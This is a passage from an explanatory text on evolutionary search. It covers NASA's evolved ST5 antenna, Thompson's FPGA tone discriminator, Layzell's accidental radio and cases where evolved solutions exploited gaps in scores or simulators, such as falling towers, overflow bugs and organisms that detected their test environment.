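In another experiment, Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved small programs, called digital organisms, to follow a trail of nutrients. An organism could sense whether there was food beneath it and which way to turn, but not whether it had reached the end. It gained points for covering more of the trail and lost points for stepping off, so the experimenters expected the best organism to take one step too many and receive a small penalty. In one run, an organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping after a fixed number, exactly at the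 end of the trail. The experimenters had thought only about what an organism could sense, and had missed that it could count its steps instead.

Evolved solutions sometimes look familiar. In the 1990s, Peter Bentley evolved tables by scoring candidates on qualities such as a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. The results included the classic table with four legs, as well as one with a heavy base and one with a weight hidden inside a flat base. Lohn told Salon that several algorithms had produced designs that inventors had already patented. If a problem has only a few good solutions, a person and a search may well end up with the same one.

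### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, or ST5, provides a much fuller record of an evolved design, from its specification to its use in space. The mission consisted of three satellites of about 25 kilograms each, built to test new technology and measure the effect of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each satellite had one antenna on the top and one on the bottom, which had to meet these requirements:

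| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmit and receive frequencies | 8,470 MHz and 7,209.125 MHz |
| Gain from 40° to 80° off the vertical, in every compass direction | At least 0 dBic |
| Voltage standing wave ratio | Below 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving |
| Input impedance | 50 ohms |
| Mass | Under 165 g |
| Size | Within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |
| Gain from 0° to 40° (added later) | At least −5 dBic |

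Gain in dBic compares the power an antenna sends in one direction with that of an ideal circularly polarised antenna that radiates equally in all directions. At 0 dBic the two are equal, and at −5 dBic the real antenna sends about a third as much. The voltage standing wave ratio measures how much of the signal bounces back where the cable meets the antenna. A ratio of 1.2 means just under 1 per cent of the power returns, and 1.5 means 4 per cent.

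*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes two genetic algorithms for shaping a wire antenna. The engineers first decided that the antenna would have four identical arms, and the algorithms shaped one arm. One algorithm stored the arm as a tree of commands. A "forward" command added wire of a given length and thickness, "rotate" commands changed the direction of the next piece, and a fork in the tree made a fork in the wire. The other algorithm allowed no forks and stored the coordinates of the bends, which took 12 numbers for an arm of four segments. In both cases, the program copied the arm three times to complete the antenna and then simulated it.

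The branching algorithm minimised the product

$$F = V \times G \times O.$$

*V* combines the standing wave ratios at the two frequencies. It rises steeply when a ratio comes close to its permitted limit and gives no further credit below 1.1. *G* and *O* depend on the gain $g_{ij}$ at about 800 directions, spaced 5° apart:

$$G = 1 + 0.1\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\;0.5-g_{ij}), \qquad O = 1 + 0.1\,n.$$

*n* is the number of directions in which the gain is below 0.01 dBic. If the gain drops to −0.5 dBic in 20 directions and is satisfactory in the rest, *G* and *O* both equal 3, so the score is nine times as bad as it would be without the drop. The target of 0.5 was slightly higher than the mission required, to leave room for errors in the simulation. The program also simulated each candidate several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness and kept the worst score, so an antenna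 couldn't score well by depending on a precision that no workshop could achieve.

Lohn and colleagues describe the best branching antenna as having an unusual, organic-looking structure that expert designers would be unlikely to produce. Its stored program also contained redundant steps, with up to a dozen rotations in a row where two would have been enough. The antenna met the gain requirement in a test chamber, but its measured standing wave ratios were slightly too high, which Lohn and colleagues attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment.

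While this antenna was going through its flight tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit and added the last requirement in the table. The four-armed design no longer worked, because its symmetry left no signal straight up. The engineers switched to a single arm and ruled out forks, which had been hard to build accurately. Because the satellites would spin at about 40 revolutions a minute, they also replaced *O* with a term that rewarded even gain all the way round. In less than a month, they had a new antenna that passed its tests. They could change the score and run the search again without working out which bend in the old antenna to change.

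A contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, had meanwhile used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound in a spiral. Linden and colleagues measured both types on a model of the satellite. Two helices together were 38 per cent efficient, one helix with one evolved antenna 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas 93 per cent. The evolved antenna also needed no phasing circuit and took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix.

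These figures overstate the case for evolution as a method, because the two teams had different targets. The contractor aimed for an additional "desired" pattern, with high gain near the horizon, and the mission's managers accepted a helix that didn't strictly meet the basic gain requirement. The evolutionary team aimed for the basic requirement and ignored the desired pattern. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) more modestly describe the antennas from their two algorithms as "comparable in performance" to the contractor's. Three copies of the evolved antenna flew from 22 March to 30 June 2006, making it the first evolved hardware in space.

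All three explanations probably apply here, but people had already narrowed the search a great deal. Lohn told Salon that his group tried to give the software as little knowledge of antennas as possible. Even so, the engineers chose to use a wire antenna and decided how many arms it would have, whether the wire could fork, and how much each angle counted.

### Telling a valid surprise from an exploit

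A surprising solution is an exploit if the designer would reject it after learning exactly how it works, however high its score. If the designer would accept it but it fails under the conditions in which people will use it, it may be a shortcut, or it may depend on an unmodelled factor that has changed.

| Solution | Would an informed designer accept it? | Does it work in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning robot | Yes, if the robot only has to reach the lamp; no, if it carries something that must not spin | Yes, in a pen shared with other robots |
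| Elbow walking | Yes, since the team wanted gaits for a damaged robot | Only a trial on a physical robot can tell |
| Step counter | Yes, if the task is to master one trail; no, if it is to follow trails in general | Only where the trail has the same length |
| Multiplexer | Yes, if the rules will stay with the same logic engine | Yes, for every input, until someone changes the order of evaluation |
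| ST5 antenna | Yes | Yes, in the test chamber and in orbit |

A group that included Ecarlat used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up, they disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around clumsily. The algorithm found a fast sweeping movement that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers open. The gripper then held the box firmly, and the arm could carry it to many positions.

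This result is an exploit if the experimenters wanted to know what an arm can do without grasping, because it restores the ability they had removed. But it is an excellent answer if they were asking how a robot with a broken gripper could keep working, provided that the gripper can survive the blows. The score is the same for either purpose. Lehman and colleagues list the case under bugs that a search has exploited, though they place the similar elbow-walking robot among the legitimate solutions.

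Hindsight makes the designer's answer less reliable, since people who like a result may decide that it was what they wanted all along. It helps to write down the purpose before the search begins. Answering the question also requires finding out how the solution works, which Lohn's first school doesn't do. Skipping this step does little harm if tests can cover everything that matters. Engineers can measure an antenna's signal in every relevant direction, and the multiplexer had a finite list of inputs. But tests can't cover every situation that a robot might meet when walking over unfamiliar ground.

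### Comparing evolved designs with human ones

The published cases don't show how often an evolutionary search beats a good engineer. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers were unlikely to submit runs that produced an ordinary design or nothing useful. Selection also affects the antenna's record, since its creators picked the best results from their runs, and Lohn, Hornby and Linden themselves put the work forward as an example of a human-competitive result.

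A fair comparison would give the human designers and the search the same specification, including any desirable extras, and have someone independent measure the results. It would involve several designers and many runs, with the failures reported, because a single designer or run may not be typical. It would also count all the work. Salon reported that the antenna's design took ten hours on 35 computers, but the three person-months are closer to the total effort, since people had to write the encoding and the fitness function and build a prototype.

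The comparison should also include a simpler search with the same encoding and the same number of evaluations. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the result came from evolution or from the simulator and the engineers' choice of antenna. The Royal Road experiments showed that adding a hill climber to the comparison can easily overturn the conclusion. Lohn and colleagues made no such comparison and didn't collect statistics over repeated runs, because their aim was to produce an antenna that met the requirements. Part of the evaluation is easier for some mathematical problems. For example, AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to vary programs, and anyone can check its new constructions against the previous records. But a list of broken records leaves out the problems on which the search failed.

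## How did evolved circuits come to use effects their designers ignored?

NASA's engineers scored their antennas in a simulator, so the search could use only the physics in the simulator. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, scored evolving circuits by running them on a real chip. Anything that affected the chip's output could affect the score, including physical effects that digital designers work to make irrelevant.

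### A chip that can become many circuits

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in the chip's memory, so loading new bits turns the chip into a different circuit. His chip, a Xilinx XC6216, had 4,096 cells. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine them with a simple logical function (for instance, "give 1 if both inputs are 1"), and pass on either the result or a neighbour's signal in each direction. All the connections ran one way, so a genetic algorithm could safely try any string of bits without joining two outputs and damaging the chip.

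Designers think of each cell as a logic gate with an output of 0 or 1. Physically, it is a group of transistors that amplifies voltages so strongly that its output usually goes to one extreme or the other. To ensure this, designers follow rules about feedback, where a cell's output travels round the circuit and affects the cell's input. Most designers let feedback act only on the ticks of a clock, which gives every voltage time to settle between ticks. The exact speed of a transistor or the charge left on a wire then makes no difference, so the designer can work entirely in 0s and 1s.

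These rules also exclude many circuits that the chip could form. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesized that conventional methods keep to limited regions of the space of possible circuits and leave most of it unexplored. Thompson's search used no clock and did not forbid feedback.

### Telling two tones apart

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes evolving a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both tones were square waves, which alternate between a high and a low voltage. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to measure time, but Thompson provided neither and limited the search to a ten-by-ten block of cells in one corner of the chip.

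Many people thought a circuit of 100 cells couldn't tell a 1 kHz wave from a 10 kHz wave. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell, so even a path through all 100 takes less than half a microsecond. Each high part of the wave lasts 50 microseconds at 10 kHz and 500 at 1 kHz. The circuit therefore couldn't time the wave just by sending a signal down a line of cells.

A candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, which allows about 10<sup>542</sup> different strings. The search started with 50 random ones. To score a string, the computer reset the chip, loaded the bits, and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. An instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

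$$\text{fitness}=\frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t\;-\;k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|,$$

where *i<sub>t</sub>* is the integrator's reading for burst *t*, *S*<sub>1</sub> is the set of 1 kHz bursts and *S*<sub>10</sub> the set of 10 kHz bursts. A circuit scores well if its average output differs a lot between the two tones.

The search would have failed without the constants *k*<sub>1</sub> = 1/30,730.746 and *k*<sub>2</sub> = 1/30,527.973. A circuit that merely copies its input has a high output half the time whichever tone is playing, so it should score zero. But a fault in the integrator, which was part of the measuring equipment, made its readings differ slightly between the two tones. With both constants set to 1, these useless circuits got a small positive score and the search got stuck on them. Thompson measured the discrepancy and chose the constants to cancel it.

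Averaging the voltage also gave partial credit, unlike Thompson's earlier scores, which were based only on whether the output was above or below the logic threshold. Scores that use a threshold can still work, however. *Evolution in Materio* describes a similar experiment that used tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz and a physical material instead of an FPGA. It scored the percentage of samples that fell on the right side of 0.1 volts, so a device could earn credit for being right part of the time, and some attempts succeeded.

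After each round of scoring, Thompson's program copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. It used crossover with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. The 5,000 generations required about 250,000 evaluations of five seconds each, or two weeks of testing with tones. The whole run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

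An oscilloscope attached to the output showed how the best circuit changed:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a very fast ripple on the high parts |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz; still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz; not steady for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with odd waveforms |
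| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches in the second case |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, without the spikes |

The neat response to the 1 kHz tone at generation 1,100 had disappeared by generation 1,400. A circuit that outputs a steady 5 volts for one tone and copies the square wave for the other produces an average difference of about 2.5 volts, half the maximum. An untidy circuit that is mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other can easily score higher. The later swap of high and low did not lower the score, because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference.

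### What did recombination contribute?

The 50 strings had become very similar before the scores began to rise. This left crossover little variation to recombine, which doesn't fit the building-block hypothesis. Thompson points instead to his colleague Inman Harvey's theory that a uniform population, or "species", can keep improving. *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way* (Harvey and Thompson, 1997) analyses the run from this point of view.

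Recombination may still have helped by combining recent mutations from different strings. Thompson's account includes no run without crossover, so the experiment doesn't show how much recombination contributed. The result is good evidence that variation and selection can work on real hardware, but little evidence that genetic algorithms are special among evolutionary searches.

### The cells that mattered

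To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again, keeping the change only if performance didn't drop. Some cells had too little influence for the program to detect, although fixing several of them together noticeably harmed performance. To test those, he watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes. He found that 32 of the 100 cells affected how well the circuit worked.

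Some of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these at a constant value, in the top left corner, had only a small effect, such as a few stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Doing the same to another, at the bottom right, disrupted the circuit badly, even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he hadn't tested either explanation.

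Popular accounts of the experiment are more dramatic than Thompson's. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says that the circuit had 37 working cells, that five of them were disconnected, and that it failed when Thompson disabled any one of the five. It names magnetic fields as the most likely link between those cells and the rest of the circuit. Thompson counted 32 working cells, and the damage from disabling the disconnected ones ranged from slight to severe.

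### How the circuit measured time

Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, later worked out most of the mechanism. They found that the circuit didn't need a continuous tone. It responded to the length of a single high pulse, and its output changed only at the moment when the input fell from high to low. The sequence goes like this:

1. The input goes high. Within about 20 nanoseconds this breaks most of the feedback loops, because a single input of 1 settles the output of certain gates whatever their other inputs are (an OR gate is an example). The one remaining loop settles too.
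2. For the rest of the pulse, whether it lasts 50 microseconds or 500, no cell switches.
3. The input goes low and releases the loops, which start to oscillate. Their first 100 nanoseconds or so of oscillation differ according to how long the pulse was.
4. Other cells turn this difference into a high or low output within 200 nanoseconds, and a loop holds the output there until the next pulse ends.

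The second step is hard to believe, since the circuit somehow retains the length of a pulse during which it was inactive. Thompson and Layzell checked carefully that it was inactive. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time and saw no activity. They also designed a small detector for pulses too brief to show up at a pin, and it detected none.

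Something that isn't a logic signal must change slowly while the input is high. The researchers guessed that it was charge building up or draining away in a part of the chip not meant to store it, an effect called parasitic capacitance. They couldn't confirm this, though they ruled out several alternatives, including heating of the chip by its own current. The circuit didn't work when they simulated it or rebuilt it from separate small chips. If stored charge is the cause, it is a clear case of an unmodelled factor.

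The disconnected cells all lay on or next to the paths that carried the crucial signals between parts of the circuit. Changing the delays on those paths in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells, so the cells probably fine-tune the delays.

Although the analysis left the central effect unexplained, it gave engineers some reassurance that the circuit would keep working. Circuits with feedback can behave well for a long time and then suddenly become erratic, which a five-second test could not reveal. In this circuit, every high pulse returns the logic to the same fixed state, so a fault of this kind is very unlikely to build up.

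### Heat, cold and a different patch of silicon

The timing of a circuit without a clock depends on resistances, capacitances and delays, all of which vary with temperature. Thompson measured the response at 31.2°C and found a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz, a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, and a mixture in between. The two test tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, were therefore well inside the steady ranges. He then warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. At 43.0°C the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped briefly to 0 volts, and at 23.5°C the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped briefly to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which the population had evolved, and its performance declined gradually outside that range.

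Thompson also loaded the final population into a different ten-by-ten region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect. After 100 more generations, the search had restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, the circuit that had done best in the new region also did worse, but another member worked perfectly. So the strings were similar, but the small differences between them were enough to suit different patches of silicon.

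Damn Interesting reports that the final program didn't work reliably on other chips of the same type. Thompson didn't test this in his 1996 experiment; he only raised the question and proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once. He and Layzell later tried the circuit on another chip and reported that it performed worse, without giving a figure. The popular claim is right in substance, but there is less evidence for it than its frequent repetition suggests.

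### Ten transistors and a radio

These effects are hard to study in FPGAs because test equipment can't reach most of the chip's insides. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) presented an alternative, a board with programmable switches that could connect plug-in components in any combination. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell) describes how Layzell used the board to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal of their own. The target frequency was 25 kHz, and the only components were ten transistors. An engineer would normally set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but capacitors large enough for low frequencies are hard to fit on a chip.

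A random tangle of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate. In preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to build on, so Layzell decided to reward any output signal, even noise. The score was

$$F=\begin{cases}a+k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}}-\left|f_{\text{target}}-f\right|\right) & \text{if } f>60\text{ Hz}\\[2mm] a & \text{if } f\le 60\text{ Hz.}\end{cases}$$

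Here *a* is the strength of the output and *f* its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken within 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest frequencies sampled are *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub>, and *k* is a constant. The term in brackets is largest when the frequency is right, and the fraction penalises an unsteady signal. A signal that averaged 25 kHz but varied between 20 and 30 would get two thirds of the full frequency reward. The 60 Hz limit was meant to exclude mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain, so Layzell had anticipated at least one kind of stray signal.

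Ten of the 20 runs produced a proper oscillator, within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also got high scores, but the oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. As far as Bird and Layzell could tell, these circuits were amplifying radio waves given off by computers in the laboratory. The reward for a strong output had favoured amplifiers, and the radio signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a frequency reward as well.

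To pick up radio signals, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the board served as the aerial, and an open programmable switch provided the input, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby, which supports this account because one would expect such a sensitive input to respond that way.

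The circuits amplified the computer's hum, and their score came from a frequency converter, not the oscilloscope. Salon simplified this in 2004 when it reported that the hum "went straight through the circuit and into the attached oscilloscope". It also said that the circuit had cheated, which is partly fair. The radio was an exploit for Layzell, who wanted oscillators, though it might have delighted someone looking for a new kind of sensor. Layzell told Salon that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor".

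The successful oscillators also depended on particular components and conditions. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when a person disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering. Once Layzell had reloaded them, they worked whether the iron was on or off, but they failed if he set the switches in a different order while loading. This suggests that they relied on some initial charge left by the loading sequence, and that the small jolt in the supply had disturbed it.

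In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope meant to observe them as a component. Its input provided a path to 0 volts through a resistance of 10 million ohms, and the circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged it.

### Why a simulation would not have produced the radio

A simulated search can also produce timing tricks that no designer planned. Layzell describes how Thompson used simulation to evolve a slow oscillator from 100 gates with delays of about a nanosecond. It ran at 4 kHz by combining two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency. Two signals at 10.000 and 10.004 MHz, for example, drift in and out of step 4,000 times a second. The solution was new, but it relied only on behavior already built into the simulator.

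Someone simulating Layzell's experiment would have included the transistors, the switches and the power supply, and probably some stray capacitance. The radio also needed the computers across the room, the radio waves they gave off, and a copper track that acted as an aerial, which the programmer would have had no reason to include. Bird and Layzell conclude that simulating the evolution of a truly new sensor is practically impossible, because the programmer has to specify in advance which outside influences can affect which parts, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the calculation manageable.

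Anyone could now add a radio source and an aerial to the simulation. This kind of repair worked in the oscilloscope case, where the simulated circuit ran once the experimenters represented the instrument by a resistance. But they knew what to add only because they had already learned it from the physical experiment. Simulating every object in the laboratory would avoid the problem in principle, but it isn't feasible. Knowing that something is missing isn't always enough, either. A simulation of the successful oscillators, with all the stray capacitance that the experimenters expected, didn't oscillate at all.

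According to Bird and Layzell, the evolved radio had one predecessor. In 1958 the cyberneticist Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them, which made threads of iron grow where the current was strongest. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day he trained one such system to distinguish a tone of 50 Hz from one of 100 Hz, and he also grew systems that responded to magnetism and to acidity. Nobody had designed a part for hearing, but the threads were sensitive to vibration, and the reward favoured growth that used this sensitivity to tell the tones apart.

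### Engineering and tinkering

Bird and Layzell explain the difference by citing the biologist François Jacob, who compared natural evolution to a tinkerer rather than an engineer. An engineer starts with a clear goal, doesn't have to build on earlier designs, and keeps subsystems apart to limit unforeseen side effects. A tinkerer uses whatever is available and turns old parts to new purposes. The bones of the mammalian middle ear are a standard example. One of them descends from a bone that supported the gills in fish, later propped up the jaw, and gradually became better at carrying vibrations.

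Layzell's search had a fixed goal, as engineering does, but it didn't require parts to be used as intended, so a track meant to carry current could become an aerial. However, the side effects that help a circuit in one room may be absent in another. Bird and Layzell compare the circuits to organisms in very stable habitats, which also tend to become specialists.

The value of this freedom is hard to judge. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need under the same restrictions, but he admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers", and he didn't set up a contest with human designers. An engineer would also have asked for a clock, so a comparison under those restrictions gives little evidence about whether anyone should build tone detectors this way.

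### Newer chips

The research depended heavily on one product, the Xilinx XC6200 series. Xilinx documented it openly, so experimenters knew what every configuration bit did. The company then discontinued it, and manufacturers moved to undocumented or encrypted formats. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Derek Whitley (not the Whitley who wrote the 1994 tutorial), Yoder and Carpenter see this as the main reason the work stopped, although other researchers blame slow evaluations and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. The explanations are compatible, and there is also a commercial one, since a manufacturer needs a design that works on every copy of a chip.

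This kind of experiment became possible again after Project IceStorm (2015) reverse-engineered the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap chip family. Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve circuits without a clock in a block of 96 cells. They first loaded a simple hand-made oscillator, a ring of cells that each trigger the next, onto four copies of the chip. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent between supposedly identical devices. An evolved circuit without a clock can come to depend on this variation, which a clocked design hides.

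They then evolved a slower oscillator that had to produce a set number of pulses per second. The score was

$$\Psi=\frac{1}{|f-n|},$$

where *f* is the target and *n* the number of pulses counted in one second. The best score took 70 generations to reach a quarter of the maximum and then jumped to the maximum within five more. This sounds like a breakthrough, but under this formula it means only that the error fell from four pulses a second to one. The winning circuit produced its pulses at irregular intervals, and over time its count strayed from the target by as much as 100. One possible reason, which Whitley and colleagues mention, is that a one-second test was too short to enforce regularity. A count also carries no information about the spacing of the pulses, so evenly and unevenly spaced ones score the same.

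Their transfer test is more direct than anything in Thompson's 1996 experiment. They loaded the evolved oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third produced a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. On the original chip, heating to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output died, and the output recovered when the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip to 7°C, the circuit gave no normal output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up. This was a single, unstable circuit, so we can't infer from it how often evolved circuits fail to transfer, but it confirms that dependence on a particular chip wasn't peculiar to 1990s hardware.

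*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful repeat of the tone experiment on an iCE40, using a method that loads more than 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier ones. Loading had been a serious bottleneck, taking about 3.5 seconds per circuit in Whitley's set-up. Free tools have also made such experiments easier to set up. BitstreamEvolution, an open-source program for evolving iCE40 circuits, needs only the chip's board, a small microcontroller to measure the output, and an ordinary computer. The repeat doesn't show that the new circuit measures time in the same way as the old one, and finding out would require probing it as patiently as Thompson and Layzell probed theirs.

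## What happens when the simulator or the score has a gap?

Unlike a physical circuit, a simulated candidate can't use effects that the simulator leaves out, but it can benefit from the simulator's mistakes, and the search will keep it if they raise its score. The fitness function can also reward something other than what the designer wanted, even when every measurement is accurate. These cases differ in what would happen if someone built the candidate. If it would behave as it did in the simulation but still be useless, the gap is in the score. If it would behave differently, the gap is in the simulator.

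### Gaps in the score

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. The search varied the body and the network together. For movement on land, a creature's score was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snakelike movements, but Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

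A creature can score well on average speed by growing tall and falling over. When a thin tower topples about its base, its centre moves sideways by half the tower's height. A 10-metre tower therefore moves 5 metres, which averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. A mutation that lengthens a block raises the score immediately, whereas a leg is of little use until a network moves it in a suitable rhythm. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measurement began, so that falling over no longer counted.

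Peter Krcah needed more than one attempt to repair his score. He bred creatures to jump, and at first he scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Typical results were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm. If the centre of gravity is halfway up, theirs reached roughly 14.5 cm, while that of a motionless 30 cm tower is already at 15 cm. Some runs did produce towers. Krcah then measured how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. A standing tower now scored nothing, but some very tall creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the part being measured, high into the air. Scoring the height of whichever block was lowest at each moment would have excluded this trick, since the head was near the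 ground while the foot was up.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms withstand harmful mutations, which required stopping them from getting faster at copying themselves. His system measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population rose anyway. The test environment, unlike the normal one, always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal ones. Organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that boosted their copying rate only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in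 the normal environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors there.

Sometimes a score measures the right thing but omits a limit that everyone takes for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as designs that another optimisation method had identified as probably the best possible. It met the formal specification, but one lens was over 20 metres thick because the specification set no maximum thickness.

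Other omissions are harder to put into a formula. Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The score was a standard geological measure of how well the waves lined up. The best candidates scored very well, but an expert immediately saw that they were chaotic piles of angular rocks that no one with experience of seismic data would accept. Excluding them would require someone to specify what plausible rock layers look like.

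### Gaps in the simulator

Sims had a different problem when he evolved swimmers. A simulator advances in short time steps, and the Euler method, which he used at first, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. This works well for slow movements but can create energy in fast ones. A weight on a frictionless spring is a simple case. If each step lasts *h* seconds and the weight oscillates with angular frequency *ω* (2π times the number of oscillations per second), one step multiplies its energy by

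$$1+(h\omega)^2.$$

If *hω* is 0.01, the energy grows by 1 per cent in 100 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, *hω* is 0.1 and the energy grows by a factor of 1.01<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.7, whereas a real spring would gain no energy. Sims's creatures twitched small parts of their bodies very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he evolved jumpers, some creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After he fixed these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that didn't violate the laws of physics.

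Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the shapes of soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The search for fast robots then produced bodies of only a few cells. With long steps, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. A cell moving at half a metre per second travels half a millimetre in a one-millisecond step but a centimetre in a 20-millisecond step. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which added energy that the robots had not produced and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. In response, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum robot size and changed the rule for step length.

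In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to write software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to it. Programs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected to need many generations, but almost perfect solutions appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator. The evolved programs produced a force so large that the number didn't fit in the memory set aside for it and rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does when it runs out of digits. The simulator then sometimes recorded no force and therefore no stress. A check for numbers outside the permitted range would catch this, and Feldt later proposed using evolutionary search to find faults in software.

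William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy structures of carbon, like the hollow molecule called a buckyball. They scored each structure using a model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, because the model gave that arrangement a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues describe the model as well vetted, so ordinary checking hadn't revealed either fault. People tend to test a model on arrangements they consider possible, but a search also tries others and keeps whatever scores best.

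An exploit can keep working if people will use the solution in the same simulated world where it evolved. A group at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert and found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly without advancing the game to the next level. This raised the record for such programs from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The bug is in the game itself, so the player can get those points outside the experiment too. It counts as an exploit only because the researchers wanted to know how well an algorithm could learn to play.

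### What the collection can and cannot establish

Lehman and colleagues collected cases from robotics, optics, physics, geology and games, which is good evidence that exploits can occur in many kinds of evolutionary search. Some cases involved gaps in the data, as when networks relied on the order in which food and poison appeared. But we can't estimate how often exploits occur from a selection of surprising stories, which also leaves out any exploits that no one noticed. The true rate could be lower or higher than the stories suggest.

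Lehman and colleagues say that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often through a mismatch between what they intended to select for and what they actually selected for. This is an informed opinion, but it only compares kinds of surprise and doesn't estimate how often the mismatch occurs. Most of the accounts come from the experimenters themselves, some decades after the event. Automatic program repair has better evidence on frequency, because other researchers checked the results of a whole published evaluation.

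### How GenProg repairs a program

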